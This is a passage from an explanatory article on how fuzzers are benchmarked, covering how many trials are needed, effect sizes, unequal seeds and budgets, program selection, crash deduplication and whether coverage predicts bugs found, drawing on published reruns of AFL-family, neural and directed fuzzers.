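So the 30 trials that Klees and colleagues used are about right for detecting a large effect by the more lenient standard, but ten are too few by either standard.

Most researchers think in terms of percentage gains rather than win rates. If results follow bell curves with equal spread, A's chance of beating B is Φ(gain/(√2 × CV)), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above the mean. With a CV of 10% and a true gain of 10%, A's win rate is Φ(0.71), or 0.76, and the stricter standard requires about 27 runs per fuzzer. A gain of 5% requires about 95 runs, and a gain of 1% about 2,270. For small gains, halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of runs.

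At 24 hours per run, confirming that 5% gain on a single program takes about 4,600 hours of processor time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even with only 20 runs per fuzzer on each program, testing five fuzzers on 23 programs would take 55,200 hours.

The same calculation gives the smallest gain that a researcher can reliably detect with a given number of runs. This is about twice the CV with 10 runs of each fuzzer, 1.2 times the CV with 20, and half the CV with 100. For throughput on openssl, where the CV in the fixed-number runs was 2.9%, 20 runs can detect a gain of 3.5%. On lcms, the gain would have to exceed 53%. Even with no target program, cloud noise hides throughput gains below about 4%.

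These figures are rough because the formula is an approximation, which Zhang and colleagues consider valid for about ten or more runs, and because the conversion from gains to win rates can be badly wrong when the data are skewed. For example, a few extreme runs on sqlite3 inflate the CV, so the formula would give a far higher number of runs than a rank-based test probably needs.

### Which fuzzers can 20 runs separate?

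Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to the archived coverage data from 20 of the programs, comparing every pair of the 11 fuzzers. For about 55% of the pairs, 20 runs of each fuzzer were enough to detect the difference. Another 30% needed more than 20 runs, but the archive contained enough. For the remaining 15%, even the hundred or more archived runs were too few.

The number of runs needed varied widely between programs. On libpng, 20 runs were enough for most pairs of fuzzers. On mbedtls, an encryption library, nearly every pair needed more. AFL averaged 5.8% more coverage there than AFLFast, but its results varied so much that telling the two apart took 51 runs of each. Telling apart MOpt and FairFuzz, two other descendants of AFL, took 21,212 runs of each.

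Eight of the 11 fuzzers belong to the AFL family, and close relatives often perform almost identically on a given program, so the other 45% don't mean the benchmark failed. If two fuzzers differ so little that it would take 21,212 day-long runs to notice, no user needs to know which is better. The formula also assumes that the observed difference is the true one. If a pair has no real difference, the observed difference is noise, and so is the number of runs calculated from it.

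But new fuzzers are often modifications of existing ones, and their developers naturally compare them with the original. On each of the 20 programs, at least one pair of fuzzers in the AFL family took more than 20 runs to tell apart. A small gain over AFL reported after five or ten trials may well be real, but the experiment gives little reason to believe it.

### Should researchers pick programs that show a difference?

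Zhang and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot experiment on many programs to find those that separate fuzzers well, then using most of the computing time on these, instead of having everyone run thousands of trials. This saves money because if every fuzzer quickly reaches the same code in a program, more runs on it won't show which fuzzer is better.

The selected programs could exaggerate the difference between fuzzers. In the archived data, AFL and AFL++ had average coverage within 5% of each other on 16 of the 22 programs. On the other six, AFL++ was ahead by 20% or more, and on libpcap it covered 4,443 regions to AFL's 102. Someone who kept only those six programs would conclude that AFL++ is vastly better, but its median gain over all 22 is about 1%. A developer who wants to know what to expect on a new program needs to see both the large gains on the six programs and the small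 median gain overall.

Paaßen, Surminski and colleagues (2021), in *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!*, show how much the choice of test programs can matter. They compared eight versions of AFL and its relatives on 42 small programs with one known bug each, and recalculated the ranking for random subsets of the programs. Some subsets of 15 reversed the order of the two best fuzzers. Even with subsets of 35, AFL++ could rank above or below FairFuzz. Since random selection can change the ranking this much, a researcher who selects programs after seeing how the new fuzzer performs on them can distort it much more.

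Researchers can limit the damage by running the pilot with existing fuzzers only, so that the new one has no influence on the selection. They should also leave the pilot runs out of the final analysis, since a program may have been selected because of a lucky run. Schloegel and colleagues repeat a suggestion by Böhme and colleagues to split the programs into two sets, one for developing a fuzzer and one for the final evaluation. With these precautions, a pilot seems a sensible way to choose programs for testing *whether* two fuzzers differ, but estimating *how much* they differ in ordinary use still requires programs chosen for some other reason.

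### How many runs do the guides recommend?

Arcuri and Briand make the most demanding recommendation. They advise thousands of runs where possible, because even 100 have sometimes been too few to confirm a difference that the data seemed to show. They point out that the popular minimum of 30 is a rule of thumb from behavioral science, and they know of no evidence that it suits randomized software tools. They argue that running a program again takes only computer time, whereas a psychologist has to find another volunteer.

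That is good advice for a tool that finishes in seconds. But running a thousand day-long trials of each of two fuzzers on one program would take 48,000 hours, nearly as many as Klees and colleagues used for their entire study. Arcuri and Briand make an exception for resource-intensive tests, which surely include fuzzing.

Paaßen and colleagues instead measured how the number of trials affects results. Their framework, SENF (Statistical Evaluation of Fuzzers), follows *A Hitchhiker's guide to statistical tests for assessing randomized algorithms*, Arcuri and Briand's longer guide of 2014. Their experiments took over 280,000 hours of processor time. After 10 trials per program, AFL and FairFuzz clearly outperformed AFLFast, but after 30 trials all three were level. AFL++ was only slightly ahead of AFL and FairFuzz after 10 trials and further ahead after 30.

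They conclude that researchers with little computing time should run more trials rather than longer ones. Thirty 8-hour trials use as much computing time as ten 24-hour trials, and 8 hours was the shortest time they considered safe for their own programs. Shorter trials are less suitable for larger programs, where a fuzzer may need half a day to reach the part that contains the bugs.

Following Arcuri and Briand's recommendations, SENF applies the U test to the time a fuzzer takes to find a bug and Fisher's exact test to whether it finds the bug at all. The effect size for Fisher's test is the odds ratio. If fuzzer A finds a bug in 15 of 20 runs, its odds are 15 to 5, and if fuzzer B finds it in 10 of 20, its odds are 10 to 10, so the odds ratio is 3. That advantage looks large, but Fisher's test gives p = 0.19. Recording only whether a fuzzer found the bug gives less information than recording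 how long it took, so the comparison needs more runs.

The two tests can also favor different fuzzers. AFL++ was third of eight in SENF's ranking by time, but slightly behind FairFuzz and AFLFast in the ranking by whether a fuzzer found the bug at all. A simple ranking by the average number of bugs found put AFL++ seventh. Paaßen and colleagues attribute the gap between third and seventh place to differences that are not statistically significant, but at least part of it probably arises because only the ranking by time accounts for speed.

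### What more runs cannot fix

At 1,000 runs per fuzzer, the U test will usually detect a difference even when one fuzzer wins only 54% of the pairings, so the effect size and its confidence interval become more informative than the p-value. The interval is also useful with few runs. For two similar fuzzers with 20 runs each, it extends about 0.18 on either side of Â12, so an estimate of 0.60 is compatible with anything from a small advantage for B to a large one for A.

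Because Â12 measures only how often one fuzzer beats another, it can make a small gain look large when results vary very little. On curl, AFL++ averaged 1.9% more coverage than AFL, and the coefficient of variation was about 0.5% for each. If coverage is normally distributed, AFL++ would win more than 99% of pairings, and a handful of trials would make the difference statistically significant. Researchers should therefore report the difference in branches or bugs alongside Â12.

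More trials on the same programs also do little to show how fuzzers would rank on other programs. *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used experiments with 20 trials per fuzzer and program, split the programs at random into two halves, and ranked the fuzzers separately on each half. It repeated this for up to 10,000 splits and measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When fuzzers were ranked by coverage, the average agreement was 0.84 on programs from FuzzBench and 0.78 on Magma, a benchmark of known bugs. When they were ranked by the number of bugs found, it was only 0.37 on FuzzBench and 0.60 on Magma.

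When Madadi and colleagues compared rankings from one program each, the agreement between rankings by bugs fell to 0.07 on FuzzBench and 0.18 on Magma. Even after 20 day-long trials per fuzzer, the ranking by bugs on one FuzzBench program barely predicts the ranking on another. Some of this disagreement is noise, because bugs are rare, and more trials would remove it. But they also looked through the FuzzBench data by hand and found that the same fuzzer often did well on one program and badly on another, and more trials would not change that.

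Their results also suggest where researchers can use fewer programs or shorter runs. For coverage on FuzzBench, either 6 of the 16 programs or one hour instead of 23 was enough to get a ranking that agreed very strongly (0.9) with the full one. For bugs, the same agreement took either 13 programs or 21 hours.

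## How do baselines, seeds, budgets and the choice of programs decide the winner?

Running more trials makes a comparison more precise but doesn't correct for unequal conditions. If one fuzzer leads because it started with better seed inputs than its rival, it will still lead after a thousand trials. Several groups have rerun published comparisons under different or more equal conditions, and in some cases the winner changed.

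### Evolution against random choice

Fuzzers have many ways to mutate an input. DARWIN, whose paper won an award at a leading security conference in 2023, adjusts how often the fuzzer uses each one while it runs, using an evolutionary rule that varies the frequencies and keeps the variations that work well. In the paper's own experiments, DARWIN had the highest median coverage on 15 of 19 programs, although its overall gain over AFL was only 1.73%.

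Schloegel and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of eight fuzzers, including DARWIN. In their rerun on FuzzBench, DARWIN had the highest median on 4 of 18 programs, did worse than at least one older fuzzer on 2, and tied with one on the other 12. FuzzBench still ranked it above AFL and MOpt overall. DARWIN's developers had moved MOpt's code to a newer version of AFL and may have disabled some of its mutations by mistake, which could explain some of the discrepancy with their original results. Others cannot check this because the developers did not publish that version.

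Even a clear win over AFL would not have shown that evolution helps. DARWIN changes the frequencies during the run and uses evolution to choose the new ones. Either could explain a gain, and so could an unrelated detail of the code. Schloegel and colleagues therefore wrote a variant of DARWIN that changes the frequencies at regular intervals but picks the new ones at random. They found no significant difference in coverage between this variant and the original.

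The evolutionary rule may still be useful. If the comparison used ten trials, the paper's default, it could have detected only a large effect. But the rule was the paper's main contribution, and a version without it did about as well. Researchers could test an auditing agent's new tool the same way, by comparing the agent with a copy whose tool returns random results.

Researchers call this kind of experiment an ablation. It helps people building the next fuzzer decide which part of DARWIN is worth copying, but someone who wants to find bugs needs to know whether DARWIN beats the best existing fuzzer, such as AFL++. Of the 150 papers that Schloegel and colleagues reviewed, 30 left out at least one relevant rival, and four did not compare their fuzzer with the tool it was built on.

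*Registered Report*, a dissection of the old fuzzer AFL, describes experiments that each isolate one of its design choices, such as how it mutates inputs or decides which to try next. In the preliminary findings, some of these choices are associated with more coverage or more bugs, while others mainly affect how usable and reliable AFL is.

### An outdated version of the rival

FuzzJIT looks for bugs in the compilers inside web browsers' JavaScript engines. Its developers started from Fuzzilli, an established fuzzer for the same engines, and reported that FuzzJIT covered much more code. Schloegel and colleagues found the opposite:

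| JavaScript engine | Reported change in coverage over Fuzzilli | Change in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScriptCore | +33% | −2% |
| V8 | +21% | −3% |
| SpiderMonkey | +16% | −12% |

They looked for the cause but did not find it, and FuzzJIT's developers did not answer their request for help. Their best guess is that the developers compared FuzzJIT with an old version of Fuzzilli. The rival fuzzers in the original experiment came from a benchmark collection that contains an outdated Fuzzilli, while FuzzJIT uses a newer one. If so, FuzzJIT got credit for improvements that Fuzzilli's developers had made between the two versions.

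An outdated Fuzzilli can't fully explain the discrepancy, though, because FuzzJIT's own results changed too. The FuzzJIT paper also reports that 90–97% of the programs FuzzJIT generated ran without an uncaught error, compared with 63–64% for Fuzzilli. In the rerun, Fuzzilli scored about 67%, close to the original figure, but FuzzJIT scored only 64–66%. Perhaps the published version of FuzzJIT differs from the one in the paper, or one of the two groups configured it wrongly.

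### Neural fuzzers and a disputed rerun

*NEUZZ* (2018) proposed using a neural network to decide which parts of an input to change. Changing one byte may send a program down a different branch, while changing another does nothing, so a fuzzer has no slope to follow. Neuzz therefore trains a neural network to predict which edges (jumps between blocks of code) an input will cover. The network's output changes smoothly, so Neuzz can calculate how strongly each byte affects the prediction for a chosen edge and mutate the bytes that matter most. Researchers call this neural program smoothing.

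*Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller, 2023) compared six fuzzers on 23 programs, with thirty 24-hour trials for each combination. The 4,140 trials took more than 11 years of processor time. Three of the fuzzers use neural networks: Neuzz, its extension PreFuzz, and Neuzz++, the researchers' own version of Neuzz for AFL++. The other three are AFL, AFL++ and Havoc-MAB, a recent variant of AFL that learns which mutations to combine.

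Neuzz and PreFuzz are extensions of AFL, but AFL covered more code than Neuzz on 20 of the 23 programs and more than PreFuzz on 18. AFL++ did best overall, with the highest coverage on 10 programs. Later papers on neural program smoothing had not compared against AFL++ or libFuzzer, although both were available and strong.

Neuzz and PreFuzz run plain AFL for the first hour to collect training data. On nine programs, Neuzz found almost nothing new after that hour, and the same was true of PreFuzz on five. Nicolae and colleagues then tested how well the network predicts coverage, using their own version as a stand-in for all three. On pcre2, a library for matching text patterns, its predictions were 96% accurate, but a network that always predicted "not covered" would have been just as accurate, because the inputs covered only 4.3% of the edges on average. When the network predicted that an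 input would cover an edge, it was right only about 4% of the time.

They also found that a technical setting can change the ranking even when every fuzzer gets the same one. Normally, AFL++ users keep the target program running and feed it one input after another, which is called persistent mode. Earlier papers on neural fuzzers seem to have written each input to a file and restarted the program every time. Nicolae and colleagues tried this slower method on four programs, with ten trials each, and measured how coverage changed:

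| Program | AFL | AFL++ | Neuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| harfbuzz | −8.9% | −60.2% | −3.4% |
| libjpeg | −2.8% | −55.7% | −8.9% |
| sqlite | +0.1% | −57.4% | −4.9% |
| woff2 | −34.5% | −84.3% | −43.8% |

Losses this large would put AFL++ far behind AFL on all four programs, which may explain why AFL++ did worse than AFL in the original Havoc-MAB experiments even though it usually ranks near the top. The slower method did not explain everything, since Nicolae and colleagues still could not reproduce the reported advantage of Neuzz and PreFuzz over AFL.

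A year later, *Comment on Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2024) argued that the rerun contained several fatal bugs and errors in its setup, and that Neuzz still beats AFL on FuzzBench's programs once these are fixed. It also rejected the analysis of why neural fuzzers fail.

It is therefore unclear whether Neuzz beats AFL, and running 30 trials per fuzzer did not prevent the dispute. A tool's developers can get the baseline wrong, but researchers who rerun the tool can also make setup mistakes, and they have less experience with it than its developers do. Either way, the case for using Neuzz in practice is weak, because the rebuttal's conclusion defends Neuzz's lead over the original AFL, not over AFL++.

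The result for Neuzz++ depends less on that dispute, because Neuzz++ adds the neural network to AFL++, so plain AFL++ serves as the ablation. On 16 of the 23 programs, all the Neuzz++ trials together reached less than 0.5% more edges beyond those AFL++ had reached. This is decent evidence that the network adds little to a modern fuzzer, provided that Nicolae and colleagues implemented the idea well.

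### The files a fuzzer starts with

When Klees and colleagues found AFLFast far ahead of AFL on nm, both fuzzers had started from an empty file, as in the original AFLFast paper. Klees and colleagues repeated the experiment with one valid seed per program. For nm and objdump they used a compiled "hello world" program, for cxxfilt 16 random characters, and for FFmpeg a short video that they had generated. The median numbers of crashes after 24 hours were:

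| Program | Empty file: AFL / AFLFast | Valid seed: AFL / AFLFast | p-value with valid seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| nm | 448 / 1,239 | 23 / 24 | 0.83 |
| objdump | 6.5 / 29 | 5 / 6 | below 0.01 |
| cxxfilt | 540.5 / 1,400 | 572.5 / 1,364 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| FFmpeg | 382.5 / 369.5 | 102 / 129 | below 0.05 |

With a valid seed, AFLFast lost its lead on nm, and its lead on objdump shrank. It kept its lead on cxxfilt and gained one on FFmpeg. Choosing a different seed file could therefore have changed AFLFast's reported results considerably, even with the same fuzzer.

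The choice of seed matters even when testing coverage tracking, the most basic idea in modern fuzzing. Klees and colleagues also ran AFL with coverage tracking turned off, so that it mutated inputs blindly. On FFmpeg, blind AFL found no crashes from the empty file. From the valid video, it found about 5,000, compared with 102 for normal AFL, though many of these crashes may come from the same few bugs. Results can also differ greatly between valid files. With a single video obtained in another way, AFL and AFLFast each found fewer than five crashes.

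It isn't obvious which seeds to use. Klees and colleagues recommend testing several kinds, including the empty file, which works for any program that reads files and leaves researchers nothing to choose. But people who fuzz an image library usually have some images, and may care little about how a fuzzer performs without them. FuzzBench's developers advise against starting from a seed collection that already covers nearly everything fuzzers can reach, because then no fuzzer can add much and all of them look alike.

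Better seeds can also help users find more bugs. *SeedAIchemy* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to write search terms and then collects suitable files from the internet. Starting from these files, AFL++ triggered an average of 34 known bugs in 24 hours on the Magma benchmark, compared with 20 from a naive collection. If two different fuzzers had each started from one of these collections, a reader would probably have attributed the difference to the fuzzers.

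Something like this may have happened with PolyFuzz, a fuzzer for software that mixes programming languages. For a test of the Python image library Pillow, the published files include 58 seeds for PolyFuzz and 39 for its rival Atheris. Schloegel and colleagues ran PolyFuzz on both sets and measured coverage before any fuzzing. It covered 814 edges with its own seeds and 218 with the Atheris seeds.

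They couldn't measure how much this affected the final result, because the developers had not published their modified version of Atheris. The developers replied that they had given all fuzzers the same seeds but had not kept them, so the published files may differ from those used in the experiment. Schloegel and colleagues recommend reporting the coverage of the initial seeds, which would settle such questions. In 8 of the 150 papers they surveyed, the fuzzers started from different seeds. Three of these papers had a technical reason, for instance that a competing fuzzer could not read a certain kind of input.

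Even identical seeds can favor one side. Wolff and colleagues compared four fuzzers on lcms, the color-management library, using seeds that either libFuzzer or AFL had generated in earlier runs. One of the four, Entropic, is a variant of libFuzzer. The rankings by coverage were:

| Place | Seeds from libFuzzer | Seeds from AFL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AFL++ | Entropic |
| 2 | Entropic | libFuzzer |
| 3 | AFL | AFL++ |
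| 4 | libFuzzer | AFL |

AFL's estimated chance of beating libFuzzer fell from 85% with libFuzzer's seeds to less than 1% with AFL's own. Wolff and colleagues suspect that seeds from one fuzzer put that fuzzer and its relatives at a disadvantage. This makes sense, because a fuzzer's saved inputs already cover the code it reaches easily, leaving the code it has trouble reaching. But all four fuzzers did worse with AFL's seeds, so the two collections must also have differed in some other way.

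### What counts as an equal budget?

Schloegel and colleagues found that in 8 of the 150 papers, the fuzzers had not received equal computing resources. One paper gave the rival fuzzer more, which only strengthens its result. In two others, the fuzzers ran on different numbers of processor cores, and in one of these the new fuzzer had twice as many as the others. One paper allowed each fuzzer the same number of inputs instead of the same time, which hides the disadvantage of being slow. In the remaining four, the new fuzzer had time to analyze the program or prepare its seeds before the clock started.

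For another 23 papers, Schloegel and colleagues could not tell whether the budgets were equal.

A difference in computing budget matters more when the claimed gain is small. Late in a run, new code becomes so hard to reach that a steady rise in coverage takes exponentially more inputs. So doubling the number of cores may add only a little coverage by the end of a day, but that could easily account for a claimed gain of 1 or 2%.

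Leaving out preparation time can be reasonable. A company that fuzzes the same program every night for a year can analyze it once and reuse the result, so an hour of preparation adds almost no time per run, but the hour counts in full for someone who fuzzes a program once. Authors could report total time with and without preparation, but Schloegel and colleagues found that they rarely explained their choice.

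Equalizing different kinds of hardware is even harder. Nicolae and colleagues gave each neural fuzzer a processor core and a graphics card, while AFL and AFL++ had only the core. They also made Neuzz++ stop fuzzing while its network trained, so that training time counted. The neural fuzzers' poor results are more convincing because they had extra hardware, although the graphics cards seem to have mattered little. In a smaller test without them, coverage was lower in 9 of 12 comparisons, usually by a few percent or less.

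Human effort is part of the budget too, and no survey has measured it. Developers may spend months tuning their own fuzzer and then run the rival with its default settings. They may even change the test conditions. MemLock's developers, for example, lowered a memory limit in one target program, which made the bugs they were looking for easier to trigger.

### Which programs favor which fuzzers?

In a 2022 FuzzBench experiment with 11 fuzzers and 23 programs, most fuzzers had an average rank between 4.5 and 6.5, but individual programs often had clear winners, so the choice of programs can decide the ranking. The original tests of AFLFast used tools for compiled code, such as nm, on which it does well when the seed is an empty file. Readers might have been less impressed if the tests had included gif2png and FFmpeg, on which AFLFast had no significant advantage.

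Wolff and colleagues tried to work out which properties of a program and its seeds favor which fuzzer. The 2022 version of their paper describes the following method:

1. Take four fuzzers (AFL, AFL++, libFuzzer and Entropic) and 11 programs, and plan 24 day-long trials for each combination.
2. For each trial, draw a new set of seeds at random from the large collection that Google's OSS-Fuzz service has built up for that program. Some sets are small and others large, but all four fuzzers start from the same one.
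3. Record the properties of the seeds (the code they already cover, their average size and how long they take to run) and the size of the program.
4. Convert these measurements to ranks, so that a few extreme values can't dominate the result.
5. Rank the four fuzzers by coverage within each trial, with first place for the best.
6. Fit a linear regression that predicts a fuzzer's place from the properties, the choice of fuzzer, and the *interaction* of the two, which allows a property to help one fuzzer and hurt another.

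The interaction is the important part. Consider only program size, and let X be the number of positions by which a program is larger than the median one. With libFuzzer as the reference, the estimates are:

libFuzzer's place = α + 0.12X

AFL++'s place = α − 1.1 + 0.12X − 0.22X

Here α is libFuzzer's predicted place on the median program when the seeds are small and fast and cover little code. A lower number means a better place, so AFL++ finishes 1.1 places ahead of libFuzzer on that program. In general its lead is 1.1 + 0.22X, which grows to 2.2 places on the largest of the 11 programs (X = 5) and disappears on the smallest (X = −5). AFL++'s lead of about one place therefore holds only for a benchmark with a certain mix of program sizes.

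The full model has similar terms for each property and each fuzzer. LibFuzzer also does worse when the seeds already cover more code, whereas AFL does better. If libFuzzer generated much of the OSS-Fuzz collection, this may be the same effect as on lcms. Entropic's rank depends least on these properties. Seed properties generally affect the ranking less than program size does, but large differences between seeds seem enough to change it.

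These are averages, and individual programs can differ from them. As the initial coverage rises, AFL++ improves relative to Entropic on libjpeg but gets worse relative to it on libpcap. Wolff and colleagues' model fit much better, explaining 81% of the variation in rank, when they let the effects differ between programs. That is a reason to test on many programs, since a user can't predict what will happen on libpcap just by correcting for program size.

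The evidence about seeds is also stronger than the evidence about program size. Wolff and colleagues varied the seeds at random, so a consistent effect probably comes from the seeds. They could not assign program size at random, and large programs may differ from small ones in many other respects. The more than a thousand trials also cover only 11 program sizes.

A controlled experiment changes only one property, which makes it clearer what caused a difference in results. In the current version of *Fuzzing* (2022, revised 2025), Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury added such experiments alongside their regression. They keep the regression for cases where changing exactly one property is impractical or impossible. Using both methods, they identify several new properties that can significantly affect which fuzzer does better.

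Another way to isolate a property is to generate programs that differ only in that property. *Program Feature-Based Benchmarking for Fuzz Testing*, by Miao, Kummita and colleagues, presents a benchmark that does this by letting researchers set each program feature separately. Someone still has to show that fuzzers behave the same way on ordinary programs as they do on generated ones.

### Is AFL++ tuned to FuzzBench?

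A benchmark that many developers use can become less informative over time. AFL++'s developers used FuzzBench heavily while improving their fuzzer. According to the 2022 version of Wolff and colleagues' paper, more than 100 FuzzBench experiments had included AFL++ in the previous two years. The paper quotes the security researcher Brandon Falk, who worried about "people optimizing against a benchmark, not reality".

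Developers who tune a fuzzer on FuzzBench can be misled in two ways. If they try many changes and keep those that look better, some useless ones will pass by luck. These false improvements should disappear in a new experiment on the same programs. A change may also really help on FuzzBench's programs, perhaps because several of them read similar file formats, but do nothing elsewhere. That gain will persist however often the experiment is rerun on the same programs, so only an experiment on other programs can reveal the problem.

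Falk's worry is plausible, but it is not a measurement. AFL++ did less well in Paaßen and colleagues' experiments, as one would expect if its developers had tuned it to FuzzBench. But those experiments also used much smaller programs and counted bugs rather than coverage, and either difference could explain the result.

*Green Fuzzer Benchmarking* (2023) warns that developers can also tune a fuzzer to particular seeds when a benchmark always starts from the same ones. Its benchmark, GreenBench, pairs each program with various seed inputs and treats each pair as a separate test.

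The usual remedy for tuning is to split the programs into a development set and an evaluation set, as Böhme and colleagues proposed. This works only if developers don't use the evaluation set until the end. If they change their fuzzer because of a bad result on the evaluation set, those programs become part of development too. When the benchmark is public, readers have to trust that developers didn't test on the evaluation set early.

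Splitting the programs also makes each set smaller. This matters most when researchers rank fuzzers by bugs found, because those rankings agreed poorly between the random halves that Madadi and colleagues compared. If a new fuzzer finds the most bugs on the development programs but ranks fifth on the others, its developers may have overfitted it, or the drop may reflect normal disagreement between two sets of programs. One way to tell is to check how much the ranks of older fuzzers, which nobody tuned to either set, change between the two.

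## Can crash counts or code coverage stand in for bugs?

People run fuzzers to find bugs, but most of the comparisons described so far count something else. Klees and colleagues counted crashes, and FuzzBench users normally rank fuzzers by code coverage. Of the 150 papers that Schloegel and colleagues reviewed, 77% measure some kind of coverage and 71% use bugs as a metric. Software can count crashes and coverage automatically, whereas counting bugs usually takes human work. But a proxy is only useful for comparing fuzzers if the fuzzer that scores best on it would usually find the most bugs too.

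### 57,142 crashes from nine bugs

AFL treats a crash as unique if the input ran an edge that no earlier crashing input had run, or skipped an edge that all of them had run. This helps separate bugs, because different bugs usually lie on different paths through the program, but a real program can also have thousands of paths to the same bug. For example, suppose a function always crashes, and the program calls it from one place if the input begins with "a" and from another if it doesn't. AFL will report two unique crashes for one bug.

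Klees and colleagues measured the effect on cxxfilt, one of the programs in their comparison of AFL and AFLFast. Its developers had fixed most of the bugs since the version under test, so the fixes could show which crashes belonged together:

1. They built a copy of cxxfilt for every later change to its source code, 812 versions in all.
2. They ran all 57,142 crashing inputs on each version, with extra checks that report memory errors even when the program does not crash.
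3. When an input stopped causing errors, they attributed it to the bug that this change had fixed.
4. They read each of these changes to make sure that it fixed only one bug, and split one large change into five.

Nearly all the inputs came from nine bugs, so AFL's rule overstated the number of bugs by a factor of about 6,300. Three of the bugs accounted for 98% of the inputs, and every run found those three. Only two inputs triggered the rarest bug. Finding it would add almost nothing to a fuzzer's crash count, even though nearly every other run missed it.

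AFLFast's median crash count on cxxfilt was 2.6 times AFL's, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰. When Klees and colleagues counted bugs in the same runs, AFLFast was only slightly ahead, with p = 0.066. AFLFast may well find a few more bugs than AFL on this program, but the crash counts made its advantage look much larger and more certain than it was. Klees and colleagues made this comparison for only one program, and they say it is an open question whether others show the same pattern.

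Schloegel and colleagues found a similar discrepancy with MemLock, the fuzzer that looks for inputs that make programs run out of memory. On three programs, MemLock found significantly more unique crashes than AFL. When they traced these crashes to their causes, partly by hand, they counted three bugs for MemLock and four for AFL. A difference of one bug doesn't show that AFL is better, but MemLock's extra crashes are not evidence that it finds more bugs. MemLock may produce more crashes partly because it favors inputs that make the program nest function calls more deeply, which can produce many variants of the same crash.

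### Grouping crashes by location

A common alternative, stack hashing, groups crashes by where the program was when it crashed. A running program has a list of unfinished function calls, known as the call stack. Researchers take the most recent few entries, usually three to five, and treat crashes with the same entries as one bug.

On cxxfilt, stack hashing with three entries produced 595 groups for the nine bugs. That is about 66 times the true count, though far closer to it than the result of AFL's rule. About 16% of the groups also combined crashes from more than one bug. The rarest bug had no group of its own, so a researcher who relied on stack hashing would have missed it.

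Changing the number of entries makes one mistake less likely but the other more likely. Suppose a function damages some text and passes it to a printing function, which crashes. If two parts of the program call the faulty function, a long list of entries makes one bug look like two. If a second faulty function passes damaged text to the same printing function, a short list makes two bugs look like one.

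Newer tools have not solved this problem. *GPTrace* (2025), which groups crashes with a language model, tested three existing tools. It found that Crashwalk splits bugs into far too many groups, while DeFault and Igor merge too many different bugs. Careful grouping can also be slow. Igor's developers recommend a preparatory step of 15 minutes per crashing input, which would have taken nearly 4,000 hours of processor time on GPTrace's test data.

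*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models find bugs, also identifies a crash by the type of fault and up to three function names, because tracing every crash to its cause by hand would be impractical. It runs each input three times and counts the crash only if all three runs give the same result. This removes unreliable crashes, but one bug can still be counted several times.

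### Which crashes count as the right bug?

Directed fuzzers try to reach a particular line of code and trigger a bug there, for example to test a recent change. Their developers usually compare them by how long they take to trigger one known bug. This avoids counting bugs, but someone still has to decide which crashes that bug caused, a step called crash triage.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Directed Fuzzers*, tested how much this decision matters. They ran five directed fuzzers on 12 known bugs, 160 times each, for up to 24 hours per run. One of the bugs is in libming, a collection of tools for Flash files. The program reads too far into a list, and depending on how the computer has arranged its memory, it may crash at any of six lines. The public bug report mentions only one of them. The median time to find the bug, in seconds, depended heavily on which lines the researchers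 accepted:

| Accepted crash locations | AFLGo | Beacon | WindRanger | SelectFuzz | DAFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reported line | 1,418 | 1,069 | 487 | 1,777 | 1,218 |
| Four lines in the same function | 167 | 177 | 174 | 218 | 103 |
| All six lines | 159 | 155 | 155 | 200 | 93 |

Under the strict rule, WindRanger is more than twice as fast as any other fuzzer, and DAFL is third. If all six lines count, DAFL is clearly the fastest. Both rules are defensible, though Kim and colleagues think all six lines belong to the same bug.

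Klees and colleagues attributed a crash to a bug if the developers' fix prevented it, but this check can also give wrong results. The developers of cxxfilt fixed one endless recursion incompletely and later added a second fix. If a crash counts only when the first fix prevents it, DAFL found the bug in 63 of 160 runs and the other four fuzzers in 8 to 16. With both fixes, DAFL drops from first to last, finding the bug in 71 runs while the others found it in at least 158. Kim and colleagues also found an input that triggers one bug in the original program and a different bug in the fixed one. Because the input still crashes the fixed program, the check would miss the first bug.

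Similar mistakes may have affected the cxxfilt labels in the 2018 experiment, but they could hardly explain the gap between nine bugs and 57,142 crashes.

Kim and colleagues reviewed 14 papers on directed fuzzers. Only 9 name the triage method, and only 5 describe it in enough detail for others to repeat it. Kim and colleagues want researchers to publish the whole procedure. They also point out that the Mann-Whitney U test does not properly handle runs that end before the fuzzer finds the bug. They recommend survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

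### The case for coverage

The basic argument for coverage is that a fuzzer cannot find a bug in code it never runs. Coverage also gives a result for every program, while bugs are often too rare to compare fuzzers by. If no fuzzer finds a bug, the bug count is zero for both a good fuzzer and a broken one.

Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran into this problem even though they had chosen program versions known to contain many bugs. They ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 trials of 23 hours for each combination. On seven of the programs, at most two fuzzers found any bug, so the main analysis uses the other 17. Counting the bugs also took a lot of work. Software sorted the 341,595 bug reports into 409 groups, which two engineers then reviewed by hand to identify 235 distinct bugs.

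The main argument against coverage is that running a faulty line is often not enough to trigger the bug. In the earlier example of a program with too little memory for a name, every input with a name runs the faulty code, but only a long name causes a crash. A fuzzer that tries one short name covers that code but misses the bug. Klees and colleagues saw no fundamental reason why more coverage should mean finding more bugs, and recommended coverage only as a secondary measure.

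Coverage also gives little information about the later part of a run. In experiments by Böhme and colleagues, the fuzzers took less than 15 minutes to reach most of the branches they would ever reach, but they kept finding bugs for hours.

### Why a correlation of 0.91 isn't enough

Böhme and colleagues first measured how coverage and the number of bugs found are related over the course of a run. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities always rise together and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.91 over the 17 programs, which is very strong. They then ranked the ten fuzzers on each program, once by average coverage and once by average number of bugs found. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was only 0.50.

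An invented example shows how both can be true. Each cell gives the number of branches covered and bugs found so far:

| Fuzzer | 1 hour | 6 hours | 23 hours | Final rank by branches | Final rank by bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 / 1 | 5,300 / 3 | 5,600 / 4 | 1 | 3 |
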